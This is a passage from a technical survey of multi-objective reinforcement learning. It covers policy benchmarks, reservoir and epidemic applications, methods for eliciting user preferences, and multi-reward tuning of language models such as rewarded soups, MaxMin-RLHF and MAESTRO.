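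They compared the result with four other methods on seven robot tasks, with ten seeds each. Hypervolume was about 132 percent higher than CAPQL's, and expected utility was about 35 percent higher. Both figures describe the same policies, but hypervolume multiplies the objectives together. If a policy's scores on two objectives both rise by half, its hypervolume, measured from zero, rises by 125 percent and its utility by 50 percent.

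Predicting probabilities made the biggest difference. A plain network trained that way did at least as well as the modern design trained on averages. Enlarging CAPQL's original network did not help.

This result affects the comparison between training one network and training many. PGMORL, which trains separate policies, beat CAPQL in the combined results for both measures. With the new network, the single policy's hypervolume was about 35 percent higher than PGMORL's, after one million training steps compared with PGMORL's 12 to 120 million. PGMORL stayed slightly ahead on the swimming robot. But PGMORL kept its old networks, so the experiment does not show which approach would do better if both used the new design.

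The experiment also does not show that the agent follows preferences better. Štafa and colleagues ran the agent at 100 weights and scored the resulting set of policies. For each weight, the expected utility formula takes the maximum over that set, even if the agent produced the best policy when given a different weight. In six of the seven tasks, every objective includes a bonus for not failing. A robot that learns to stay upright therefore gains on all objectives, and its hypervolume rises even if it never adjusts to the user's preferences.

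### Improving every objective at once

Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, avoid the question of obedience by training a stored set of policies. Their method also does without user preferences during most of the training. For each policy, it calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would affect each objective, which gives one gradient $\nabla J_i$ per objective. It then looks for the mixture of gradients with the smallest length:

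$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla J_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first improves speed at a rate of 2, and raising the second improves energy saving at a rate of 1. The gradients are therefore (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their shortest weighted average puts 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, giving the direction (0.4, 0.8). A small step in this direction improves both objectives at a rate of 0.8. If the shortest weighted average has length zero, no small step improves every objective, and the policy may be Pareto-optimal.

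The method updates eight policies in parallel, chosen from different parts of the front. Later in training, it also picks neighbouring policies on either side of a large gap and trains them towards each other. Hu and Luo tested it on seven robot tasks with six runs each. It had the highest average hypervolume on all seven, leading by 18 percent on the walker but by only 0.1 percent over PGMORL on the half-cheetah. Its results on the walker also varied much less between runs. Removing the gap-filling step lowered hypervolume on the walker by 7 percent and made sparsity 13 times worse.

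A zero-length mixture is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality, and Hu and Luo acknowledge that training can stop at a local optimum. Their evidence for better Pareto fronts therefore comes from experiments rather than from the mathematics.

Hu and Luo's figures are also not comparable with those of Štafa and colleagues. PGMORL reached a hypervolume of 44.8 million on the humanoid robot in Hu and Luo's tests, but 21.2 million in the later tests by Štafa and colleagues. This difference is larger than the lead either group reports for its own method on that task.

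### Policies for dams and epidemics

Water managers were choosing from sets of policies before most of these methods existed. According to *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020), asking decision-makers for their preferences first can hide options they would have wanted to see, so planners compute the trade-offs and ask afterwards. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning method from 2010 that learned water-release policies for every weighting of the objectives in one training run, about as accurately as separate runs for each.

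The usual tool for planning dam releases is an evolutionary search over the parameters of a release rule. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compares this search with three multi-objective learning algorithms. The study simulated four dams on the Nile over 20 years, with monthly release decisions. The objectives were irrigation in Egypt, irrigation in Sudan, the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower from Ethiopia's new dam. The results are averages over five seeds.

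| Method | Hypervolume, relative to evolutionary search | Policies found | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 100% | 327 | 4.0 |
| GPI-LS, based on generalized policy improvement | 68% | 41 | 150.6 |
| Pareto conditioned networks | 10% | 51 | 7.8 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 | 7.7 |

CAPQL has the best sparsity score of the learning algorithms, but its nine policies cover almost nothing. The specialist method performed clearly better than the learning algorithms, but it may have had more data. It evaluated 20,000 candidate policies, and if each evaluation covered the full 20 years, it simulated 4.8 million months, compared with 200,000 for the learning algorithms. Osika and colleagues chose both budgets based on when progress levelled off. They attribute the learning algorithms' weaker results to poor exploration, since different seeds found different parts of the front.

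Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) applied Pareto conditioned networks to Belgium's exit from its first COVID-19 lockdown, in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*. They used an epidemic model that had informed policymakers at the time. Each week, the agent chose what share of normal contacts to allow at work, at school and in leisure. Its two objectives were to limit infections or hospital admissions and to limit the number of contacts people missed. The learned policies relaxed restrictions when hospital admissions were low enough.

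The policies were not deployed in either case. The Nile policies ran only in simulation, and the Belgian study appeared two years after the decisions it modelled. Belgian officials had received advice based on the epidemic model, but the learned policies did not exist yet. In both cases, people are meant to look at the predicted outcomes and pick a policy, which is the less demanding use. A network that responded incorrectly to its input would do less damage there than in a robot that immediately acts on weights from its owner.

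### What survives training, and how to test the rest

The set-max rule over measured policies is as safe with trained networks as with exact solvers, as long as the policies are used under the same conditions in which they were tested.

The guarantees for corner weights and generalized policy improvement assume exact solutions, so with trained networks they tend to hold but can fail. Methods built on generalized policy improvement still often do well, as they did on the half-cheetah and, compared with other learning algorithms, on the Nile. But on the humanoid robot, Štafa and colleagues measured a hypervolume of zero for GPI-LS after 200,000 steps. There was never a guarantee that a single network would respond sensibly to its preference weights, and the Snake results show that it can do so for one objective but not for another.

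A fair test would record the return for each requested weight, including weights the agent never trained on, and report the utility that users receive. The test would also compare this utility with what users would get from the best policy for each of them in the agent's own set, and from one fixed policy used for everyone. The network that reads its input backwards gives users a utility of 4.35, whereas the best of its own policies for each user would have given 9.45 and policy B alone would have given 7.5. The first gap measures the utility lost by selecting the wrong policies, and the second shows that users would be better off if they all got policy B.

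Testers should measure the selected policies again in fresh episodes, so that lucky runs don't inflate the results, and report results for every seed instead of only the best one. Competing algorithms need the same environment version, a similar amount of data and equally modern networks. If specialists already have a method for the problem, as they do for reservoirs, the comparison should include it.

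## Finding out which preference applies

A network that follows its preference weights perfectly still serves a customer badly if those weights are wrong. The last task in Hayes and colleagues' workflow for designers is therefore to design a way for the user to select a policy when several remain. Users can state weights, choose from a display of outcomes, or answer questions. The agent can also infer what they want from their actions.

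Stating weights is the quickest method, and it works well if the objectives share a unit such as money. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) warns that without a shared unit, choosing the weight is hard and sometimes unrealistic. A delivery customer who asks for "70 percent speed" may mean only that speed matters more than energy. That vagueness is harmless here, because policy A is best at every speed weight from 0.5 up. It would matter if a customer said 0.5 but meant 0.3.

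### Choosing from a display

The epidemic-control tool in that 2020 paper lets officials choose a policy without specifying weights. It solves the problem for various weights, simulates each resulting policy, and shows the range of costs to expect from each. Officials commit only to the next action and choose again at the next decision point, so their priorities can change in between.

But a display of returns can hide differences that matter. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasure on both sides of the start. Two policies can collect nearly the same treasure there in nearly the same time, even though one steers left and the other right. If the waters on the left are closed to the submarine, the user can't tell from the returns which policy to avoid.

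One method records 50 runs of each policy and trains a network to summarise each run in three numbers, so that similar runs lie close together. It then flags pairs of policies that are neighbours on the Pareto front but behave very differently. Among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, those with similar returns usually behaved similarly. But in one flagged pair, one policy made the robot lunge forward with its torso, while the other kept it upright with smaller, smoother movements. On the half-cheetah, even the pairs picked out for inspection looked almost the same to a human observer. A person still has to watch the runs and decide whether the difference matters, and may conclude that the designers left out an objective.

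Few users would want to inspect 160 policies one by one. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups policies by behavior and returns together, so that a user can look at a few groups first.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (March 2026) tried to explain in *TREX* which behaviors produce a given trade-off. They ran a trained agent at fixed weights, cut the runs into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and grouped similar segments into clusters. They then trained one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies on all but one cluster each. If leaving out a cluster raises one return and lowers the other, the behavior in that cluster probably helps produce the trade-off.

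The clearest effects appeared on the half-cheetah at equal weights.

| Training data for the copy | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 (small, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 (longer, faster strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 (longer, faster strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Clusters 0 and 2 fit the explanation, but cluster 1 doesn't, since removing fast strides should have made the robot slower. The copies are also imperfect substitutes for the original agent, which had a speed return of 1,975, and some of the differences may come from retraining. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, leaving out any one of six clusters changed each return by at most 5 percent.

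Neither Mone and colleagues nor Rajapakse and colleagues tested their tools on people who had to choose a policy; the researchers judged the robots' movements themselves. Their experiments therefore do not show how well users choose from a front, or whether such explanations help them.

### Asking only what the decision needs

If the questions are well chosen, a user may not need to study the front at all. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier proposed using minimax regret to decide what to ask and when to stop. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers know nothing about a customer's weight on speed, $w$, and must pick one policy or a random mixture of policies. Their best choice has a maximum regret of 4.5. They then ask whether $w$ is at least 0.5, the midpoint of its range.

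| What the engineers know | Policy with the smallest worst-case regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| $0 \leq w \leq 1$ | 75 percent B, 25 percent A | 4.5 |
| Yes: $0.5 \leq w \leq 1$ | A | 0 |
| No: $0 \leq w \leq 0.5$ | 60 percent D, 40 percent B | 1.2 |
| No, then yes: $0.25 \leq w \leq 0.5$ | 80 percent B, 20 percent D | 0.4 |
| No, then no: $0 \leq w \leq 0.25$ | D | 0 |

After a "yes", half of the original range is still possible, but A is the best policy throughout it, so asking whether $w$ is 0.6 or 0.9 would waste the customer's time. After a "no", the engineers can ask again or accept a regret of at most 1.2.

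In Regan and Boutilier's general problem, the reward for each state-action pair is unknown but has an upper and a lower bound. The possible rewards form a box with one dimension per pair. A bound query is the question "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint between that reward's bounds, so either answer cuts the box in half.

To choose the pair, the program first computes the minimax-regret policy and the adversary's reply, which consists of a reward and a rival policy. For each pair, it then multiplies the width of the interval by the expected number of discounted visits under whichever policy visits the pair more, and it asks about the pair with the largest product. A pair with an interval of width 10 scores 0 if neither policy visits it, whereas a pair with an interval of width 2 and three expected discounted visits scores 6. Learning more about a reward that affects neither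 policy's value cannot reduce the current regret, however uncertain that reward is.

The program then recomputes the regret and repeats. It can stop as soon as the largest regret falls to a level the user accepts.

Answering a yes-or-no question about a number is easier than naming the number, but it still requires some sense of the scale. Decision analysts can turn the question into a choice with a "standard gamble". If the worst reward is 0 and the best is 1, asking whether an outcome is worth at least 0.6 means asking whether the user would take it over a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best reward and a 40 percent chance of the worst.

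### How quickly regret fell

Regan and Boutilier first tested the method on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. On average, the largest regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions proved it.

At the end, the total width of the intervals was still 68 percent of the original. A simpler rule that always halved the widest interval cut the total width to 16 percent but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-based rule selected no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

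The second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the rewards on average. When the program maximized the lowest possible value instead of minimizing regret, its questions covered 68 percent of the rewards and its policies were worse. In that application, the servers would have to run long simulations to answer the questions.

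Answering two hundred questions would exhaust most people. The number of questions depends on how many unknown numbers affect the choice, so a designer who can describe the reward with a few features needs far fewer questions. The answers in these tests also all came from a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake.

### Comparing outcomes instead of numbers

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* argues that bound queries can be hard to answer, so it asks users to compare bundles of rewards instead. If the user's rewards rank $r_1 < r_2 < r_3$, it might ask whether receiving $r_1$ and $r_3$ is at least as good as receiving $r_2$ twice. With $r_1$ set to 0 and $r_3$ to 1, a "yes" means that $r_2$ is at most 0.5. Before each question, a linear program checks whether earlier answers already imply the result. The method also reduces the number of questions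 by waiting until it has all the options for a state, since a third option may beat both of the options it would have asked about.

Comparing whole policies narrows the range of possible weights in the same way. A customer who prefers A's scores of (14, 1) to B's (8, 7) reveals that $w$ is at least 0.5, without being asked about weights. Preferring B to D reveals that $w$ is at least 0.3. With two objectives and a stored convex coverage set, the engineers can halve the list of candidate policies with each comparison, so 14 comparisons are enough even for 10,000 policies.

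*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) gives an algorithm with guarantees for finding one user's best policy from comparisons between policies. Because a policy is hard to picture, the paper also proposes showing each one as a small set of weighted example runs. For every user, this set has exactly the same value as the policy.

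The engineers can also infer $w$ from the customer's behavior instead of from answers. If the customer drives the robot by hand and achieves B's scores, and the engineers assume that the customer acted optimally, then $w$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If they assume only that the customer came within 1 point of the best value, $w$ lies between 0.2 and about 0.58. These ranges can be wrong if the customer is less skilled than assumed. Envelope Q-learning's search for hidden weights avoids that assumption, but it needs a score for each run.

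### Learning several objectives from comparisons

So far the designers have known how to measure speed and energy saving, and only the weights were missing. Sometimes nobody can write down the objectives either. In July 2025 Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to learn them from a teacher who sees two short segments of behavior together with a weight vector, and says which segment is better under those weights. A network $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ outputs one reward per objective. It is fitted so that the probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 0 is

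$$\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_0}+e^{G_1}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual link between rewards and choices. Envelope Q-learning then trains a preference-conditioned policy on the learned rewards.

Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's answers are enough to find every policy on a convex front, and that a reward model that matches every answer leads to the right policies. The teacher must be able to compare any two segments under any weights, without contradictions or changes of mind. The proof also assumes that the best policy stays the same within some fixed distance of every weight vector. This assumption fails for the robot near $w = 0.5$, though a fine enough grid of weights would still find A, B and D. They prove no bound for a reward model that is slightly wrong.

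In the experiments, the learned rewards did about as well as the true ones on Deep Sea Treasure and the fruit tree. They did better than the true rewards on a highway task but led to a lower hypervolume on a resource-gathering task, where rewards are rare. The teacher was again a program that computed its answers from the true reward, and each round could require 3,000 answers. A human teacher would also have to imagine caring 70 percent about speed and 30 percent about energy, which is close to the skill people lack.

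*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) likewise recovers a vector of rewards from comparisons, but allows for noisy answers.

### When neither option is better

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (July 2026) dropped the stated weights and let the expert call two runs "incomparable", as well as answer "the first", "the second" or "equally good". Researchers usually discard "incomparable" answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that the objectives conflict.

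Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the two runs on each of $d$ objectives. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$:

$$\text{first: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Delta_i, \quad \text{second: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Delta_i, \quad \text{equal: } \alpha, \quad \text{incomparable: } \kappa\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\boldsymbol{\Delta}) + \beta.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. A run with B's scores beats one with E's by (2, 2), and a run with A's scores differs from one with D's by (13, −9). The components of each difference add up to 4, but the expert picks B over E about 66 percent of the time and calls A and D incomparable more than 99 percent of the time.

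The theory assumes that the number of objectives is known and that each is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, with bounds on the weights and on the differences between runs. The expert's answers must follow the model. If the fitting procedure finds the best fit to $N$ comparisons, the gap between the true and the predicted answer probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at most of order

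$$d^{3/2}\,k\,/\sqrt{N},$$

leaving out those bounds and logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. But ordinary training may stop at a fit that is only locally best. The bound then gains a term proportional to how often the expert answers "incomparable", and more data does not shrink it. Drago and colleagues give an efficient way around this for two objectives, and leave the case of three open.

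Predicting the answers to comparisons perfectly does not reveal the objectives. The answers determine the sum of the objectives, but with two objectives they don't determine which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same answers.

The guarantees for the Pareto front assume a model that predicts the answers exactly; an appendix works out how sampling error affects the front. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, this kind of guarantee holds exactly only when the weights are close to equal. For other weights, the policy is approximately Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy beats it on all three objectives by more than a certain margin. At the extreme weights, the theorem's margin is at most a quarter of the largest range of any objective.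 With more than three objectives, there is no such bound unless the weights are close to equal.

The learned front may also be incomplete. The designer cannot infer $\kappa$ from the comparisons and has to fix it in advance, preferably too high rather than too low. If the robot's engineers set it three times too high, the learned rewards cover only true weights between 1/3 and 2/3, and the front is missing policy D. The two learned objectives also have no names, so a customer would still have to look at the outcomes to choose.

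### Preferences that do not hold still

All these methods assume that the user has a stable preference. Yang and colleagues point out that a robot's owner may want speed while energy is plentiful and care when it runs low, but the engineers can ask again when that happens. Inconsistent answers are a worse problem, for example if the same person gives different weights on the same day because the question was worded differently.

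Proponents of regret-based elicitation reply that a decision rarely needs exact weights. A customer who wavers between weights of 0.6 and 0.9 gets policy A either way. One who wavers between 0.45 and 0.55 may get A or B, which are very different policies, but loses at most 0.6 under either weight. Regan and Boutilier's first experiment supports this reply, since two thirds of the uncertainty remained when the regret reached zero.

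The reply is weaker if a customer gives a wrong answer. A customer whose weight is 0.4 but who says it is at least 0.5 will get A, worth 6.2 instead of B's 7.4, and the program will report a regret of zero. Engineers who allow for answers off by up to 0.1 would conclude only that $w$ is at least 0.4, and would correctly report that A's regret may be as high as 1.2.

Some people may have no fixed exchange rate between objectives. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people postponed decisions more often when the options conflicted, and those allowed to postpone chose more consistently than those who had to decide. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is close to the number in the question. For a customer torn between A and B, this would put $w$ near 0.5, even though the customer may have meant that no such number exists. More questions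 about weights won't help that customer, who could instead watch A and B at work and pick one.

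## Language models trained on several rewards

Developers of language models face the same choices when they want a chatbot to be helpful, avoid harm and keep its answers short. To tune a model from human feedback, developers collect people's comparisons of pairs of responses and use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward model, a network that scores any response. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

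*One Model for All* (2026) points out that training a language model on a single reward model commits it to one average preference, chosen by its developers. If they instead fit a separate reward model for each goal, the problem becomes multi-objective. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe this problem as a decision process in which the prompt is the starting state and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). All the rewards arrive when the response is complete.

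The penalty makes this problem smoother than the delivery robot's. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model, $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ the scores of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy for weights $\mathbf{w}$ is then

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a full answer, which scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, or a refusal, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the full answer 50 percent of the time at equal weights, and 73 percent of the time when the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.75. The probability of a full answer changes gradually with the weight, whereas the robot's best policy jumped from B to A at a single weight.

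### Averaging the parameters of separate models

Training one model for every weighting is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,\ \ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

Averaging the models is different from picking one of them at random for each response, which yields the average of their scores. The method relies on the hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as high as this average on every reward.

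Rame and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter language model that summarised news. One reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. Averaging two trained models in different proportions gave almost the same front as training a separate model for each of many weightings. The area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for the averages and 0.340 for the separate models. On Reddit posts, the averages did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

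It may seem odd that averaging the parameters of a nonlinear network works at all. Rame and colleagues prove that it is optimal if each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2.$$

The best parameters for a preference $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are then a weighted average of the trained models' parameters, with weights $\lambda_i$ proportional to $\mu_i \eta_i$, so the weights can differ from the preference. For example, if the first reward falls three times as steeply as the second, the best average for a user who cares equally about both is 75 percent the first model and 25 percent the second.

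The quadratic form is a reasonable approximation when tuning changes the parameters only a little. But a reward may be much more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and a single mixing proportion can't suit them all. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness along any parameter, and let $\Delta$ be the amount each reward loses if the other reward's model replaces its own. For equal preference weights, the bound on the loss simplifies to

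$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2 \Delta,$$

which is about 3 percent of $\Delta$ for $M = 2$ and 17 percent for $M = 10$. Strongly opposed rewards tend to have larger ratios, and they also push the models further apart, where the quadratic approximation is worse. In image captioning, training on the weighted sum did better than averaging when one of the two metrics conflicted with most of the others.

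### Two uses of the formula for the best policy

Rearranging the formula for $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ shows that $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi_{\mathbf{w}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model, and developers can fit it directly to people's comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends this to several objectives. Its method takes comparisons on one objective, accounts for the others with reward models fitted beforehand, and trains a language model for the weighted sum without reinforcement learning. Each weighting still needs its own language model, so the result is a stored set of policies.

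The formula also shows how to combine finished models. If $\pi_i$ is the best policy for reward $i$ alone, with the same penalty, then

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}.$$

Multi-objective decoding, introduced in 2024, applies this rule during generation by mixing the models' next-token predictions. The equation is exact for whole responses but only approximate when applied token by token. Lee and colleagues note that generating each token also requires running all the models.

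### Stating the preference in the prompt

Language models already follow instructions, so the simplest preference-conditioned policy reads the weights in its prompt. This works poorly without special training. *MATO* (2026) varied the weights on helpfulness and humour, and found that prompting alone gave high scores but a badly spread front. Several trained methods spread their results smoothly but scored lower overall. *MATO*'s own method mixes predictions for each preference and adjusts the mixture as it generates the response. It had the best front of the methods that need no training.

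Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, trains a model to imitate responses, with the scores each response achieved stated in its prompt. Like Pareto conditioned networks, it has the drawback that someone has to know what scores are possible. Panacea, also from 2024, builds the reward weights into the network's layers instead of its prompt, and trains on weights drawn from a fixed distribution.

### Serving the group that fares worst

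In these methods, the user states a preference. Developers who have to give everyone the same model can instead use the maximin value, taking the minimum over groups of people rather than over candidate rewards.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin *MaxMin-RLHF* by arguing against fitting one reward model to everyone. Suppose 80 percent of raters choose the longer of two answers with probability 0.9, and the other 20 percent choose it with probability 0.1. A single reward model fitted to all the data predicts 0.74 for everyone, which is off by 0.16 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. More data won't reduce these errors. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a language model tuned on the pooled reward then falls short of one tailored to the minority. Their lower bound on the shortfall is larger for groups that are smaller or have more unusual preferences.

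The paper's impossibility result rules out less than its name suggests. It shows only that a shared model cannot match models tailored to each group when the groups' best policies differ. A better set of reward models therefore does not remove the gap between the shared and tailored models, but it lets the developers decide which groups the shared model serves less well.

The method first sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refitting the reward models, and repeating. The language model then trains in rounds, each time on the reward of the group with the lowest current average score.

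In the experiments, GPT-4 supplied the ratings. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 72 percent accuracy and the minority's with 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. A language model tuned on that reward beat the untuned model in 55 percent of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences, but only 45 percent of those judged by the minority's. The max-min version beat it in 57.5 percent by the majority's preferences and 60 percent by the minority's. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

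The maximin value depends on where each scale's zero is set, which is a more serious problem for language models than for robots. Comparisons give only the differences between scores, so developers can't use them to set a common zero for the groups, and the choice of zero can determine which group counts as worst off.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guards against the worst-case weighting of the objectives during generation. The method samples 16 candidates for the next 16 tokens and predicts the final score on each objective if the response continued from each candidate. It then finds the weights that are worst for the model and picks the candidate with the highest weighted score. For example, if one candidate has predicted scores of (6, 1) and another has (3, 3), equal weights favour the first.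 The worst-case weights shift towards the second objective, so the method picks the second candidate.

Son and colleagues prove that the idealised policy and the worst-case weights form an equilibrium at each step, where neither side can gain by changing alone. The practical version approximates this with its 16 samples and learned predictions. The theorem treats each step separately and assumes the unmodified model will write the rest of the response.

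On prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o rated the weaker of the two qualities above the original model's in 59.1 percent of cases when responses were chosen using the worst-case weights. Equal weights achieved 57.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from choosing among candidates rather than from the weights used. Finding the worst-case weights added less than 5 percent to the running time, but both methods took about ten times as long as ordinary generation. A model trained on the chosen responses avoided this slowdown and still achieved 57.9 percent. With up to ten objectives, worst-case weights still did better than equal weights, but the worst score declined for both.

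### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

Lee and colleagues introduced MAESTRO in October 2026. It combines an adversary with a model that is given the preference in its prompt. The adversary is used only during training, to choose which preferences the model is trained on.

Earlier methods fixed this distribution in advance, and Lee and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the objectives. They used Dirichlet distributions, which have one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours nearly equal weights, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Of these three, (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

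A fixed distribution can also make it worthwhile to neglect a rare preference. If a change improves the result by 1 for 90 percent of weightings and worsens it by 1 for the rest, the average rises by 0.8. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the Dirichlet parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ during training. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)\right],$$

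where $\mathbf{V}_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)$ lists the model's average scores when its prompt states the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Training starts with all weightings equally likely and repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight weight vectors, write each into a prompt (such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), and generate a response to each.
2. Score the responses on every objective, turn the scores into approximate ranks within the batch, and combine the ranks using each response's own weights.
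3. Change $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ so that weightings with low totals become more likely.
4. Draw weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and train the model on the weighted sum of the original scores.

The ranks prevent the objective with the largest numbers from controlling the adversary. Limits on $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ keep the distribution from shrinking to a single weighting, which would train the model on only one trade-off at a time.

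Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on two collections of user questions and on Reddit posts to summarise. They compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups that trains its models on mixed rewards before averaging the models. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions, averaged over five runs. The averages and minimums in the table are taken over 11 weightings of the two objectives, and each score comes from the response to the requested weights.

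| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO also led on all three scores for humour and helpfulness. Its front matched or exceeded the one produced by training a separate model for each of the 11 weightings, which took 102 GPU hours in total. Each separate run took about nine GPU hours, and MAESTRO uses less compute because it needs only one run.

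MAESTRO's advantage largely disappeared on summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the post. Its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs, and two other methods had better average weighted scores. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a real trade-off between the objectives. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries almost independently, whereas the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked about three quarters of pairs in opposite order.

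Another test checked whether the models had learned to follow stated preferences in general. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness received prompts about humour and helpfulness, and vice versa. On these prompts, the models' scores covered four to five times the range they had covered before this training.

### What the Pareto claim assumes

The theorem behind MAESTRO has a strong condition, called realisability. There must be one setting of the network's parameters, $\theta^*$, that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value for every preference at once:

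$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta^*) \geq V^*(\mathbf{w}) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{w}.$$

If so, $\theta^*$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of the adversarial objective. Its policies are also approximately Pareto-optimal for weights that are all positive. This second conclusion adds little to the condition, because any policy that nearly maximises a positive weighted sum is nearly Pareto-optimal. The theorem does not show that training will find $\theta^*$, and Lee and colleagues describe the adversary's update as a heuristic.

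They also acknowledge that the converse fails, because a model can do well against the adversary without being Pareto-optimal for every preference. In the delivery robot example, no agent can guarantee more than the fixed mixture of B and D, so an adversary free to pick any single weighting would give the robot no reason to respond to its customers. MAESTRO avoids part of this problem because its distribution always covers a range of weightings, so adapting within that range raises the average.

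The adversary selects preferences with low values rather than high regret, so training may focus on preferences for which no model could score well. The Pareto claim also does not cover policies like the robot's C, because the model is trained on weighted sums of the rewards.

### Changing the parameters instead of the prompt

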